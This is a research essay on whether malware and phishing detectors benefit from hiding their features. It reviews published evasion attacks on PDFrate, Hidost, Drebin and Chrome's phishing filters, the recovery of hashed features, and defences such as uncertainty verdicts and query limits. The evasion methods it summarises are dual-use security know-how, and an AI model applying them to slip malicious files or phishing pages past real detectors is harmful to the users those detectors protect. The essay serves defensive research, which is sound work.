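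Apruzzese and Subrahmanian went further and scrambled the features themselves. Their Protective Operation Chain picks a few original features at random, applies randomly chosen operations such as a logarithm, a sine or a multiplication, and uses the result as a new feature. For example, if f₁ is the length of the address and f₂ is the number of dots in it, a detector might receive sin(f₁) + cos(f₂) instead of f₁ and f₂. In their main experiments the detector had 20 such features, and each retraining could produce a different set. The set looks promising as a key because it is random, drawn from a huge range and fairly easy to replace.

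The measured gains from scrambling are uneven. On the researchers' own collection of pages, attackers who knew half the original features cut the share of phishing caught by 25.5 per cent on average across the 13 classifiers, and scrambling reduced that loss by about five percentage points. For the random forest, however, scrambling increased the loss from 17 to 37 per cent. In one favourable case, the best classifier for a public data set caught over 90 per cent of attacks with scrambling, against 40 per cent without it. Across all attacks combined, the improvement was statistically significant on each data set. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian say that the method does not make a detector immune.

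It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping the mapping secret. Their explanation is that mixing softens the effect of each change. If two features both equal 1 and the detector receives only their sum, an attacker who sets one to 0 moves the sum from 2 to 1 and has to change the other as well to reach 0. This would be true even if the attacker knew the formula. The simulated attackers altered original features without using the mapping or adapting to the scrambled detector's outputs. To measure the value of secrecy, a tester would have to attack the same scrambled detector twice, once with the mapping and once without. The attack on KIDS is a reason to include probing in both tests.

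### When disclosure helps the defender

Even if the first three premises hold for a detector, so that publishing its features would do real harm, its owner still has to weigh that harm against what outsiders could contribute. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, either of which can be large or small. Military plans are the standard case for secrecy, because the enemy would gain much from them and few outsiders could improve them. Supporters of open-source software claim the reverse for code, because attackers learn little they could not find out anyway and many outsiders find and fix faults.

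Swire also explains why secrecy tends to work better for physical defences than for computers. A pit covered with leaves may well stop the first intruder, but it is less likely to stop the hundredth if earlier intruders survived and talked. Secrecy loses value as attacks become more frequent and as attackers learn more from each attempt and share more with one another. It keeps more of its value if the defender can alter the defence between attacks. Nearly all of these conditions count against secrecy for a malware detector that anyone can run at home. They favour it more for an internal fraud model that fraudsters can test only with stolen cards, though the model's owner may still be slow to alter the features.

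It is harder to estimate how much publishing the definitions would help defenders, because nobody knows in advance what outsiders would find. Outsiders found the leakage in the Elliptic data only after unmasking the columns. An owner could fairly reply that scrutiny helps only when someone acts on it, and that most feature lists would attract little expert attention. Both points weaken the case for publishing the definitions to everyone, but they don't justify withholding them from a few chosen testers, unless those testers are likely to leak them.

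### When secrecy raises the owner's own error

Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate, apart from any loss of scrutiny. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to prove this for strategic classification, where people adjust their features to get a favourable decision.

Their model is a game between Jury, who chooses a classifier f, and Contestant, who stands for everyone it judges. A person gains 1 from acceptance and loses 1 from rejection, so anyone facing rejection will spend up to 2 on changing their features. If f is public, people make the cheapest change that gets them accepted. If f is secret, they look at examples of other people's features and results, form an estimate f̂, and make the cheapest change that would satisfy the estimate. The owner has tuned f for people who know it. Ghalme and colleagues define the price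 of opacity as

price = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

The term err(f, f̂) is the share of people whom the classifier f judges wrongly when they respond to f̂, their estimate of it, and err(f, f) is the share it judges wrongly when they respond to f itself. If err(f, f̂) is larger than err(f, f), hiding the classifier makes it less accurate.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small misunderstanding can cause a large error. Loan applicants have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those with 0 or more deserve the loan. Applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 2 points to get it, so the bank sets its bar at 2. If the bar is public, every deserving applicant can reach it, no undeserving applicant will try, and the bank makes no errors. Now suppose the bank hides the bar and applicants estimate it at 1.9. The estimated bar gives the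 wrong result only for people with scores between 1.9 and 2, who are 0.6 per cent of the total. But every deserving applicant below 1.9 raises their score to exactly 1.9, so the bank turns down everyone who started between 0 and 2. These are 47.7 per cent of all applicants, and all of them deserve the loan. If applicants had guessed 2.1 instead, only those who started between 0 and 0.1, about 4 per cent, would have given up.

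The general condition follows in a few steps. Let E be the set of people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to f or to f̂. Divide it into E⁺, where secrecy turns a correct decision into a wrong one, and E⁻, where it turns a wrong decision into a correct one. The price is P(E⁺) − P(E⁻), which equals P(E) − 2P(E⁻). Everyone in E⁻ is someone whom the public classifier would have judged wrongly, so P(E⁻) cannot exceed err(f, f). The price must therefore be positive whenever

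P(E) > 2 err(f, f)

Hiding an accurate classifier is certain to hurt its owner if secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the public version would misclassify.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending site, using six features such as available credit and length of credit history. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when they had 4,096 each. But in a simulation with scores drawn from two overlapping groups, secrecy raised accuracy however much the applicants learned.

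The result carries over to malware only in part. The public classifier would accept everyone in E, and the secret one rejects them. Among loan applicants, many of these people deserve acceptance, so rejecting them raises the error. If only criminals adapt to a detector, then everyone in E deserves rejection, E⁺ is empty, and the price is −P(E), which is never positive. Within this model, hiding a malware detector from an audience of criminals only cannot raise its error. Real audiences are mixed, since honest app developers, shops and senders of bulk mail also adjust their behaviour to avoid false alarms. The more of them there are, the more the detector's case resembles the bank's.

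The people in the model also know the features, can see one another's values and can set their own. Only the rule that turns values into a decision is secret. Withholding a detector's feature definitions therefore leaves people with less information than Ghalme and colleagues assume. Honest users would presumably misjudge the detector more often, and so would criminals, but the theorem does not establish which effect would be larger.

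### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose two detectors, A and B, each catch 95 per cent of malicious files, with the same false-alarm rate, when their features are secret. If the feature lists leak, A's detection rate falls to 20 per cent because attackers can easily imitate what it measures, while B's falls to 90 per cent. A customer who sees only the published accuracy cannot tell the two detectors apart.

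Publishing A's features would be reckless, but keeping B's secret prevents a loss of at most five percentage points and gives up whatever outsiders might have found. The argument for secrecy is therefore most persuasive when the detector is fragile, and an owner who insists that publication would be disastrous implies that theirs is.

If p is the probability that the list has already leaked, A catches 95 − 75p per cent of malicious files on average and B catches 95 − 5p per cent, so B is better unless p is zero. Suppose instead that A catches 97 per cent while the list is secret, and therefore 97 − 77p per cent on average. An owner who compared only accuracy while the list is secret would pick A, but B would catch more on average if the chance of a leak were above 2 in 72, or about 2.8 per cent.

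The owner, at least, can measure how well its detector withstands attackers who know the features. It can give the feature list to hired attackers and count how many of their files evade detection.

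## What partial knowledge of the features gave attackers: the PDFrate study

PDFrate's designers reported that it used 202 features but published descriptions of only 135. They also ran it at pdfrate.com, where anyone could submit a file and see its score. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt what they could of PDFrate from the published descriptions and used their copy to attack the website. Although they knew nothing about a third of the features, they cut the median score of 100 malicious files from almost 100 per cent to about 33 per cent. They still concluded that designers of such detectors need to hide which features they use.

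### Why 67 features went undescribed

Smutz and Stavrou, who designed PDFrate, held back 67 features and gave scope as the reason, rather than a wish to frustrate attackers. In a 2012 technical report, they gave the total as 135 and described every feature in an appendix. In a conference paper that December, they gave the total as 202 and wrote that explaining all of them was "beyond the scope of this document".

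The detector probably gained features between the report and the conference paper. At each branch of a decision tree, a random forest considers only a random selection of the features, by default about the square root of the total. Smutz and Stavrou found that roughly three times the default worked best, and used 33 in the report and 43 in the conference paper. The square root of 135, the report's total, is 11.6, which the software rounds down to 11, and three times 11 is 33. Three times the square root of 202, the conference paper's total, is about 43. Each setting therefore fits the total in the same document, which suggests that the designers added the 67 undescribed features after writing the list.

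The PDFrate conference paper reveals the features that someone trying to protect the detector would have hidden. It names the 25 most important and explains the top six in words, including the number of "/Font" markers in the file and the total number of pixels in its images.

### The designers' own test

Smutz and Stavrou also considered attackers who know the features. For the technical report, they replaced the six most important values in the feature vectors of malicious files with random numbers, drawn from normal distributions with the means and standard deviations of the harmless files. Replacing the font count alone raised the detector's error rate from 0.12 to 13.61 per cent, and replacing all six values raised it to 23.30 per cent. Half of the 10,000 files were harmless, so if that rate covers the whole collection, nearly half of the malicious files went undetected. In the conference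 paper, the same test on 202 features raised the error rate from 0.14 to 22.30 per cent, so the additional features gave hardly any protection against this attack.

With the six features removed, the error on ordinary files was still only 0.32 per cent, because many other features carried similar information. Smutz and Stavrou preferred to keep the six and retrain. They altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way as the simulated attack, so that the forest relied less on those features. In the technical report, altering 1 per cent of the training data cut the error on attack samples from 25.68 to 1.17 per cent, while the error on ordinary files rose from 0.13 to 0.20 per cent. They concluded that the detector was robust even against an attacker who knew its top features and what it classed as normal.

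They had edited only lists of numbers, however, and acknowledged that some of the altered vectors might be inconsistent or illogical.

### The attack on the website

Šrndić and Laskov worked with real files and wrote their own extractor for the 135 described features. They refined it by submitting test PDFs to the website, which displayed some of what it had extracted, such as the number of pages. This took time and expertise, but they judged it a small hurdle for a motivated attacker.

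The attackers could change 68 of the 135 features, raising or lowering 35 of them and only raising the other 33. They added dummy content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate's extractor counts, which left the malicious part of the file intact. Wepawet, a separate malware analysis service, confirmed that the exploits in the altered files still worked.

The website offered several models. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the one trained on 10,000 documents from Contagio, a public archive, because the designers had published the list of those documents. The 100 malicious files they tried to disguise came from the same list, so the model had been trained on them. Before the attack, the model gave 97 of them a score of 100 per cent.

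The study compared four attackers, all of whom knew the 135 feature descriptions. One knew nothing else, one also had the training data, one instead knew the learning algorithm and its settings, and one had everything. Attackers without the training data used a substitute collection of the same size, gathered from Google searches and the virus-scanning site VirusTotal. Those who didn't know the algorithm trained a support vector machine, which works quite differently from PDFrate's random forest.

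Šrndić and Laskov used two methods to plan the changes. In a mimicry attack, the attacker picks a harmless file and moves every changeable feature of the malicious file towards the harmless file's values. They repeated this with 30 harmless files and submitted only the version that scored lowest on the surrogate, the attacker's own copy of the detector. The other method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the features in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score, while keeping them close to those of known harmless files. It needs a score that changes smoothly, so they could use it only with the support vector machine.

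An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to about 33 per cent with gradient descent and about 42 per cent with mimicry. An attacker who also had the training data and the algorithm lowered it to 28 per cent.

### How much the extra knowledge was worth

A median does not show how many files get past a given threshold. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, repeated the attacks with the same software and files, got very similar results, and counted the files in each score range. Each row of the table covers 100 malicious files.

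| Known besides the features | Method | Scored 25% or less | Scored between 25% and 50% | Scored 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mimicry | 2 | 70 | 28 |
| Algorithm | Mimicry | 7 | 78 | 15 |
| Training data | Mimicry | 10 | 64 | 26 |
| Algorithm and training data | Mimicry | 33 | 62 | 5 |
| Nothing | Gradient descent | 7 | 92 | 1 |
| Training data | Gradient descent | 4 | 95 | 1 |

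If the operator sets the flagging threshold at 50 per cent, an attacker who knows only the features can get 99 of the 100 files through by using gradient descent, and knowing more would barely help. If the threshold is just over 25 per cent, the same attacker gets 7 files through, while an attacker who knows everything gets 33 through. The protection an owner gains by hiding the training data and the algorithm therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

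An attacker with the training data could also build a copy of the classifier, test files on it in private, and submit only those likely to pass. Šrndić and Laskov trained a random forest on the original data, using only the 135 features, and compared its scores for the mimicry files with the website's. The median was 29 per cent on their copy and 28 per cent online. That is a close match for a copy that lacked a third of the features, especially since random forest training is itself partly random.

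With the substitute data, the copy scored its mimicry files far too low, at a median of 18 per cent compared with 37 on the website. The support vector machine trained on the same data was even worse. It classified only 61 per cent of the Contagio files correctly and mistook more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files for harmless ones before the attacker had changed anything. Even so, nearly all the files produced by gradient descent against it scored below 50 per cent on the real detector, so an attacker may not need a copy that predicts the real scores accurately.

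### Why the designers' attack failed on real files

Šrndić and Laskov also repeated the designers' test, using the ten most important features in their own copy. When they edited the vectors directly, accuracy fell much as Smutz and Stavrou had reported, but the attack was ineffective with PDFs built to match the vectors. In those PDFs, they could change only five of the ten features. Changing one or two had some effect, but each further change unintentionally altered other features.

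One file from their gradient attack shows how features constrain one another. The algorithm's target was an author field of length zero that contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The author field in the finished file had eleven characters. The target file size was minus 426,760 bytes, but the file grew from 2,726 to 26,782 bytes.

The attacks on the website worked despite such side effects because they did not depend on a few features. Gradient descent changed about 45 features in almost every file, so an attack could lower the score even if many of those features missed their targets.

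This breadth also made the designers' remedy fail. They had tested it against a six-feature attack that hardly worked on real files, and had missed the broader mimicry attack, which did work. When Šrndić and Laskov retrained their copy on examples of the six-feature kind of attack, extended to ten features, it resisted that attack, as the designers had found, but its accuracy against the mimicry files stayed below 10 per cent. Retraining on mimicry files restored the protection against mimicry. The remedy thus works if the defender guesses the attack correctly, which Šrndić and Laskov consider unrealistic.

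### Whether hiding more would have helped

Šrndić and Laskov's attacks succeeded even though they did not know a third of the features. They still argued that detectors like PDFrate have no protection against evasion unless designers hide a "critical mass" of knowledge about the features. They reasoned that such detectors measure properties that merely tend to occur in malicious files, such as missing metadata, and that an attacker who knows which properties are measured can fake them. They limited this conclusion to features that experts pick by hand because they are easy to compute. They also suggested alternatives to secrecy, including features closer to the attack code itself, such as short sequences of bytes, and combinations of several classifiers.

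The experiment shows that leaving these 67 features undescribed did not protect PDFrate. It does not show how many features a designer would have to hide, or which ones. In 2015 Smutz and Stavrou inspected the 67 and found that most of them concerned rare structural items. None was among the 20 most important features, and only 14 were among the top 100. If the undescribed features had been typical of the whole set, about 7 would have been in the top 20 and 33 in the top 100. Earlier, the designers had trained the detector on random subsets of its features and found that accuracy did not improve beyond about 130 features. The published list therefore left out little that affected the verdict.

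A designer who hid the 67 most useful features might have done better, although attackers could probably guess some of them, such as the count of scripts. To find out whether the attack needs some minimum amount of feature knowledge, researchers could repeat it with fewer and fewer definitions, removing the most important first, and see when it stops working, but neither team did this. Šrndić and Laskov left the case of attackers with little feature knowledge to future work because they knew of no technique such attackers could use, though later attacks such as EvadeML needed no feature knowledge.

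For the same reason, neither study measured the value of knowing the features. Šrndić and Laskov call feature knowledge the main cause of the detector's insecurity, and the designers agree that it matters most to an attacker, but every attacker in these comparisons had the same 135 feature descriptions. The scores show how much the training data and the algorithm add once the attacker knows the features. The features probably matter more, because the dummy content worked only if it matched the patterns that the extractor looks for. This is an inference from how the attack works, since nobody ran the attack without the descriptions.

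### The designers' response

Smutz and Stavrou did not respond by hiding more features. They noticed that the disguised files split the forest's vote, with most scores falling between 25 and 75 per cent, whereas most ordinary files scored near 0 or 100. They therefore added a verdict of "uncertain". If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the agreement among the trees is

A = 2|v − 0.5|

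A file with 80 per cent of the votes has an agreement of 0.6, and one with 50 per cent has an agreement of 0. The detector returns "uncertain" when agreement is below 0.5, meaning a score between 25 and 75 per cent. Under this rule, a disguised file fully evades detection only if it scores 25 per cent or less. As the table shows, at most 10 of the 100 files did so unless the attacker had the features, the training data and the algorithm.

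They then submitted the best-informed attacker's files to another PDFrate model, trained on more than 100,000 documents from a university network. The designers had not published which documents they used. At a 50 per cent threshold, 84 of the 100 files still passed as harmless, so keeping the training data private did not help much on its own. With the new verdict, 7 passed and 92 were marked uncertain.

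An uncertain verdict is useful only if a person or a slower program then examines the file. To estimate how many files would need examining, Smutz and Stavrou ran 12,000 files from VirusTotal through both models. The university model was uncertain about 3.68 per cent of them, and the share of malicious files that it called harmless fell from 3.57 to 1.58 per cent. The Contagio model was uncertain about 18.9 per cent. Under the ordinary 50 per cent rule, it missed 34.8 per cent of malicious files that nobody had disguised for the test, so the model that Šrndić and Laskov had attacked was weak by then. An operator can narrow the uncertain range to save work, but when Smutz and Stavrou narrowed it to scores between 35 and 65 per cent, the number of disguised files that passed the university model rose from 7 to 12.

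These results probably overstate how well the new rule works, because Smutz and Stavrou reran attacks that an earlier team had designed before the rule existed. An attacker who knew about the rule would presumably keep modifying a file until it scored below 25 per cent. Smutz and Stavrou accept that evasion remains possible and argue only that it now requires a closer imitation of harmless files.

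Smutz and Stavrou also tested an attack by Maiorca and colleagues, who hid malicious content inside ordinary PDFs instead of making malicious PDFs look ordinary. In one version, they embedded an entire malicious PDF in a compressed part of the file, which PDFrate does not read. Even with the new verdict, the Contagio model passed 93 of 100 such files as harmless and the university model passed 81. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the embedded PDF and submitted it separately, the two models gave it scores of 97.6 and 100 per cent. The attack depended on the extractor not reading the compressed part, so keeping the feature list secret would have done little to prevent it.

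Smutz and Stavrou write that evasion is much harder if a detector's details stay secret, but that the designer of a widely deployed detector has to assume attackers know them. They suggest keeping the training data private instead, since each organization can train on its own files and update them over time. In that respect, training data are more like a cryptographic key than a feature list is. Smutz and Stavrou also advise operators not to display exact scores.

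### Attackers with and without feature knowledge on Android

Demontis and colleagues came closer to comparing informed and uninformed attackers in their study of Drebin, the Android detector that adds up weighted strings. Their uninformed attacker ran malicious apps through DexGuard, a commercial program that scrambles an app's code to deter copying. With its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless apps, Drebin still caught at least 90 per cent of the scrambled malware. An attacker who knew the features, training data and weights cut detection to 60 per cent by changing only two features per app.

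Knowledge accounts for only part of that difference. DexGuard's makers did not design it to evade detectors, and it leaves most of an app's manifest unchanged. Drebin takes many of its features from this file, which declares what the app contains and which permissions it requests. An attacker trying to evade Drebin might have done better than DexGuard, even without knowing the detector's features. The two attacks also used different collections of malware. Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers with intermediate levels of knowledge, but gave all of them the full feature set, so their results do not isolate the effect of knowing the features.

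Demontis and colleagues also tested a defence that does not rely on secrecy. They retrained Drebin with a limit on the weight of any single feature, so that no small group of features could determine the classification. The attacker who knew everything then had to change fifteen features instead of two to cut detection to 60 per cent. The limit slightly lowered detection of unaltered malware, but a leak of the feature list would not undo the improvement, because the attacker in this test already had the list.

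## How hidden features have been recovered or made unnecessary

The attackers who evaded PDFrate started from a list of its features. Without such a list, an attacker can try to work out what the detector measures, or edit a malicious object by trial and error until the detector accepts it. Researchers have used both methods against the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. Google hid the filter's features from users, even though they had a copy of the filter on their computers.

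### Google's classifier and the copy in Chrome

A phishing page imitates a trusted site, such as a bank's, so that visitors will type in their passwords. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes the classifier that Google ran on its own servers to find such pages and add them to a public blacklist. Some of the classifier's features came from the page's address, text and links. Others came from Google's records, such as where the page's host was located, its PageRank (a score for how prominent a page is on the web) and how much of the domain's email was spam. The paper describes these kinds of features but gives only a few examples of the individual features, which could number more than a million in a month.

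They believed that attacks on the classifier were "either limited or expensive". A phishing page has to look like the site it imitates and ask the visitor to do something, and software can recognise both. A high PageRank would make the page less suspicious, but raising it takes a large investment. The hosting records have to be accurate for victims to reach the page.

Chrome contains a smaller version of this classifier, which checks pages that are not yet on the blacklist. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) reports reverse-engineering this version and finding features based on a page's address, structure and words, but none based on hosting or PageRank. Google had kept those features, which phishers would have found hardest to change, on its servers.

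The filter combines its features into 2,130 rules and computes

x = w₁ + Σ wᵢ · (vᵢ₁ × vᵢ₂ × …), summed over rules 2 to 2,130

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and the v's are the values of the one to four features in that rule. Most features are 1 if the page contains something and 0 otherwise, so a rule with two such features counts only when both are present. The filter flags a page at a score of 0.5, which corresponds to x = 0. An attacker can therefore get a page through by removing features that appear in rules with positive weights or adding features that appear in rules with negative ones.

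The weights were readable in the browser's memory, but Google had replaced each feature's name with a hash computed by SHA-256, a standard method. Anyone could see, for example, that one rule had two features and a weight of −1.27, but not what those features were.

### Why the hashes hid so little

Nobody knows a practical way to reverse SHA-256, but an attacker can hash a guess and check whether the result appears in the filter, because the same text always produces the same hash and computing it requires no secret. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, too many to search, but the hidden names contained ordinary words, short phrases and pieces of web addresses. Trying every string of up to eight English letters would take only about 217 billion guesses, and each guess can be checked against all the hidden features at once.

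Chrome has to compute the same hashes for every page a user visits to compare them with those in the filter. The browser therefore contains the whole feature extractor, including the exact format it gives each feature before hashing. The hashes hid only which of the extractor's possible outputs the model used. Adding a secret key to the hash would not have helped, because the browser would have needed the key too.

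Liang and colleagues found 1,009 different features. They read 14 directly from the code and recovered another 801 by guessing, which took about a day of computing time. A list of about 8,000 address endings such as ".com" revealed 69 features in five minutes on a desktop computer. Longer phrases are harder to guess blindly, but a phrase is useful to the filter only if it occurs on real pages, so an attacker can take guesses from existing text. Collections of text in seven languages revealed 292 of the 432 features based on a page's words.

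With these 815 features, the team could fully read 1,807 of the 2,130 rules and partly read another 196. They could fully read a smaller share of the most influential rules, with 66 of the 100 that counted most towards "phishing" and 77 of the 100 that counted most towards "harmless".

To keep phishers from copying their attack, Liang and colleagues did not name the data sets behind their guesses, and they used pseudonyms for the features that helped pages to pass. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, therefore had to start again with web pages they had collected themselves. They recovered 878 of the 995 features that required guessing, while the earlier team had recovered 801, and they did it in half the time. They also found a type of feature that the earlier team had not mentioned. Withholding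 the details did not stop a second research team from repeating the attack, though it may have stopped people with less skill.

### What the recovered features were worth

Liang and colleagues used the recovered rules to disguise 100 recent phishing pages, and Chrome flagged none of them. Many pages needed only one added feature to avoid detection. On average, pages needed 2.2 additions when the team added only structural features, such as links or form elements, and 3.7 when it added only words. Removing features also worked for every page and never took more than five removals.

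An imitation of Chase Bank's login page scored 0.9986 before the attack and 0.2784 after the team added six words. In the formula, x fell from about 6.6 to about −1.0, or roughly 1.3 per word on average. This filter reads the page's code, which can contain material that a visitor never sees. An attacker can therefore lower the score while keeping the page's resemblance to the original, which Whittaker and colleagues correctly said a phishing page needs.

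Some edits in the 2016 study could still spoil a page's appearance, and Lei and colleagues show an example that looks obviously wrong. They designed their own edits to avoid this, and screenshots of their altered pages matched the originals exactly.

### From words to screenshots

Liang and colleagues suggested replacing the readable features with a deep neural network, in which each high-level feature depends on the whole input in a complicated way. They expected that even an attacker with the complete model could not work out which part of a page to change.

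Google later added a neural network to Chrome alongside the older filter. Miao, Feng and colleagues examined it in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). The network takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and produces 19 scores, one for "harmless" and 18 for different kinds of phishing. Google had hashed the category names. Miao and colleagues inferred from the network's output on known phishing pages that the 18 categories probably stand for frequently imitated sites, such as Netflix and Facebook.

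The 2016 prediction was wrong, and three of its five authors were on the team that disproved it. Miao and colleagues copied the network out of the browser and rebuilt it in a form that let them calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores. An attacker with the gradients does not need to understand the learned features. The team did not need the category names either, because a page passes if all 18 phishing scores are below their thresholds.

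All 135 phishing pages in the test got past the network after the team altered them, which took an average of 10.7 minutes of computing per page. To find out whether people would notice the changes, the team showed altered and original pages to 23 computer science students. The students correctly located changes in 34 per cent of the altered pages, but also reported changes in 33 per cent of the originals.

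Only 20 of the 135 pages also had to get past the older filter, and the technique from 2016 still worked on it. Miao and colleagues ran these tests on their own server with a slightly modified version of the browser, so the results cover only the filters inside Chrome, not Google's other methods of finding phishing. By their account, when the older filter flags a page, Chrome reports it to Google, which inspects the page before Chrome blocks it. A page that evades the filter avoids that report, although Google may still learn of it from users or from spam. Google may have changed the filters since 2023.

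After the team retrained the network on 50 of the pages altered in this attack, it caught the other 85. Without retraining, the original network caught 92 of the 135 when the team slightly blurred the screenshots before classification. The team does not report a false-alarm rate for either defence, and an attacker with a copy of the retrained network could calculate new gradients.

### Searching without learning the features

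Miao and colleagues had the model, but an attacker who can only submit objects may still find one that passes. In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who receives verdicts but no scores. Their detector adds up weighted features, as Drebin does. The attacker starts with one message that the detector blocks and one that it passes. Changing one feature at a time turns the first into the second, so the verdict must flip at some step. If the messages differ in 100 yes-or-no features, the attacker can find that step in about seven queries by repeatedly halving the range. A single change there can alter the verdict, so the attacker can begin to learn which features count for and against the message.

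Lowd and Meek proved that, when all features are yes-or-no and all changes count equally, this kind of attacker can find an evasion that changes at most twice as many features as necessary. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker does not know the weights but must know the feature definitions, since each step changes one chosen feature.

EvadeML, the program that edits PDFs at random, does not need the feature definitions. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes the program, which imitates natural selection. It makes altered copies of a malicious file. A copy that still works in the sandbox gets a fitness of 0.5 minus the detector's score, so a copy with positive fitness has evaded a detector with a threshold of 0.5. The program keeps the fittest copies, alters them again and repeats the process. Xu and colleagues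 used 48 copies per round for at most 20 rounds, or up to about 960 copies for each malicious file.

EvadeML successfully disguised all 500 test files from both PDFrate and Hidost, a detector that checks which of 6,087 structural paths occur in a PDF. Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion. They reported that what they considered the strongest conceivable mimicry attack raised the number of malicious files it missed from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000. EvadeML's search against PDFrate took about a week on one desktop computer.

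The same edits often worked on many files. Inserting one page from a harmless PDF was enough to disguise 155 of the 500 files, and 15 short sequences of edits were enough for 400. The other 100 needed sequences of between 48 and 354 edits. In one file, inserting several pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43 because it also changed the counts of pages, fonts and data streams, the file size and the positions of other objects. Such side effects had ruined the PDFrate designers' six-feature attack when Šrndić and Laskov tried it on real files, but they helped here because the attacker needed only a lower score, not particular feature values.

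Xu and colleagues attacked the copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 published feature descriptions, not the PDFrate website, so their experiment does not show how much the 67 undescribed features would have slowed the search. They also assumed that the attacker knows roughly what kind of features the detector uses. Random changes to a PDF's structure would do little against a detector that examines only the scripts inside it. Hiding the general kind of feature might therefore protect a detector more than hiding the exact definitions, but there are few kinds to choose from, and Xu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that attackers know the right one.

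### How much the knowledge saved

Lei and colleagues came closer than the PDFrate study to measuring how much knowing the features helps an attacker, by comparing three attackers who tried to disguise the same pages. Chrome's filter caught 305 of the 3,000 phishing sites they started with, so only those needed disguising. The averages in this table combine their figures for separate score ranges.

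| What the attacker knew | Average changes per page | Pages that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 1.3 | 305 of 305 |
| Rules without weights | 6.0 | 305 of 305 |
| Neither | 5.0 for 298 pages, at least 543 for the other seven | 305 of 305 |

For most pages, the attacker who knew nothing about the rules needed about four more changes than the one who knew everything. Lei and colleagues use the number of changes to estimate the number of queries. Each attack took less than a second of computing time on average, so the changes saved by knowing the rules hardly matter to someone working on their own machine. But on the seven difficult pages, the uninformed attacker first altered everything it could alter safely, then added random pieces of legitimate pages, nearly all of which had no effect on the score. Six of the seven needed 543 additions and the other needed 1,032.

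The comparison probably understates the value of knowing the features. Lei and colleagues had already decoded most of them when they designed the uninformed attack. They say the attack does not use the recovered features or weights, but their general understanding of such filters guided the choice of edits. The uninformed attacker also saw the exact score after each change, which an ordinary Chrome user never sees. The team obtained it by adding one instruction to its own build of the browser.

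An attacker may not need to query the target if a similar detector is available. Lei and colleagues took pages that they had altered to get past Chrome's filter and tested them on TrafficLight, a Bitdefender browser extension that runs partly on remote servers. TrafficLight had caught only 32 of the 305 original pages. Of those 32, it missed 26 after the uninformed attack, 16 after the attack by someone who knew the rules of Chrome's filter, and none after the attack by someone who also knew the weights. The best-informed attacker had made a few changes that affected only Chrome's filter, while the uninformed attacker had changed more of the page, and many of those changes apparently affected TrafficLight too. With only 32 pages and no view of TrafficLight's workings, Lei and colleagues could only suggest that the two detectors use similar features.

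### When hiding the features slows an attacker

Secrecy protects a detector better when the detector runs on the owner's servers. Google's server classifier, as Whittaker and colleagues describe it, gave phishers no code to study and no scores. To test a page, a phisher had to get its address to the classifier through a user report or through spam received by several Gmail users. Either way, the phisher gave Google a copy of the page to learn whether its address would be blacklisted.

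Hiding the scores makes a search much harder to direct. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.93 to 0.91 knows the last change helped, but one who sees only "blocked" learns nothing until the page passes. Lei and colleagues say they need scores to guide two of their three attacks, those in which the attacker lacks the weights. Without scores, they suggest relying on what is common in legitimate pages and rare in phishing pages, but they did not test this. Evasion is still possible without scores. Lowd and Meek's attacker needs only verdicts, and so did the attacker who trained a surrogate in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment.

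A query limit slows an attack in proportion to the number of queries it needs. Suppose a service accepts ten submissions a day from each user. An attacker who needs five queries would finish on the first day, one who needs 543 would take almost eight weeks, and a full EvadeML search of 960 copies would take more than three months. Using several accounts would shorten the wait. An edit that worked on one file might also work on many others, so a limit delays the first success more than the later ones.

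An owner can also lengthen the attacker's search without secrecy, by changing the model. In Chrome's filter, some rules use a subset of a larger rule's features, so an attacker who adds the larger rule's features triggers the smaller rule too. Lei and colleagues switched off the smaller rules that count towards "harmless", then repeated the uninformed attack on 50 phishing pages they had built to be hard to disguise. The average number of operations rose from 1,332 to 3,015 for the ten highest-scoring pages, but only from 212 to 221 for the ten lowest-scoring ones. Switching off the rules did not change the verdict on any of the 305 original phishing pages or 15,000 legitimate ones.

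The owner of a remote detector can also see when someone repeatedly submits slightly different versions of one page. Lei and colleagues built Pelican, a program that compares each new page with recently caught phishing pages, and it recognised all 915 of their altered pages. Pelican works only if the classifier has already caught an earlier version. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test every version in private and release only the one that passes. Xu and colleagues assume this kind of access when they say that the operator does not adapt to the attacker's submissions.

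Delaying the response slows each query and makes its result harder to interpret, since an attacker who has submitted 20 versions in the meantime may not know which one caused the block. But it also leaves users unprotected for longer. Whittaker and colleagues report that most phishing pages lasted less than a day, so a delay of a few hours could leave a page unblocked for much of its life. Delay is probably better suited to abuse that causes harm slowly, such as fake accounts that send spam over several weeks. Whittaker and colleagues also point out that evading the classifier helps a phisher only temporarily, because the more people a page reaches, the more likely someone is to report it.

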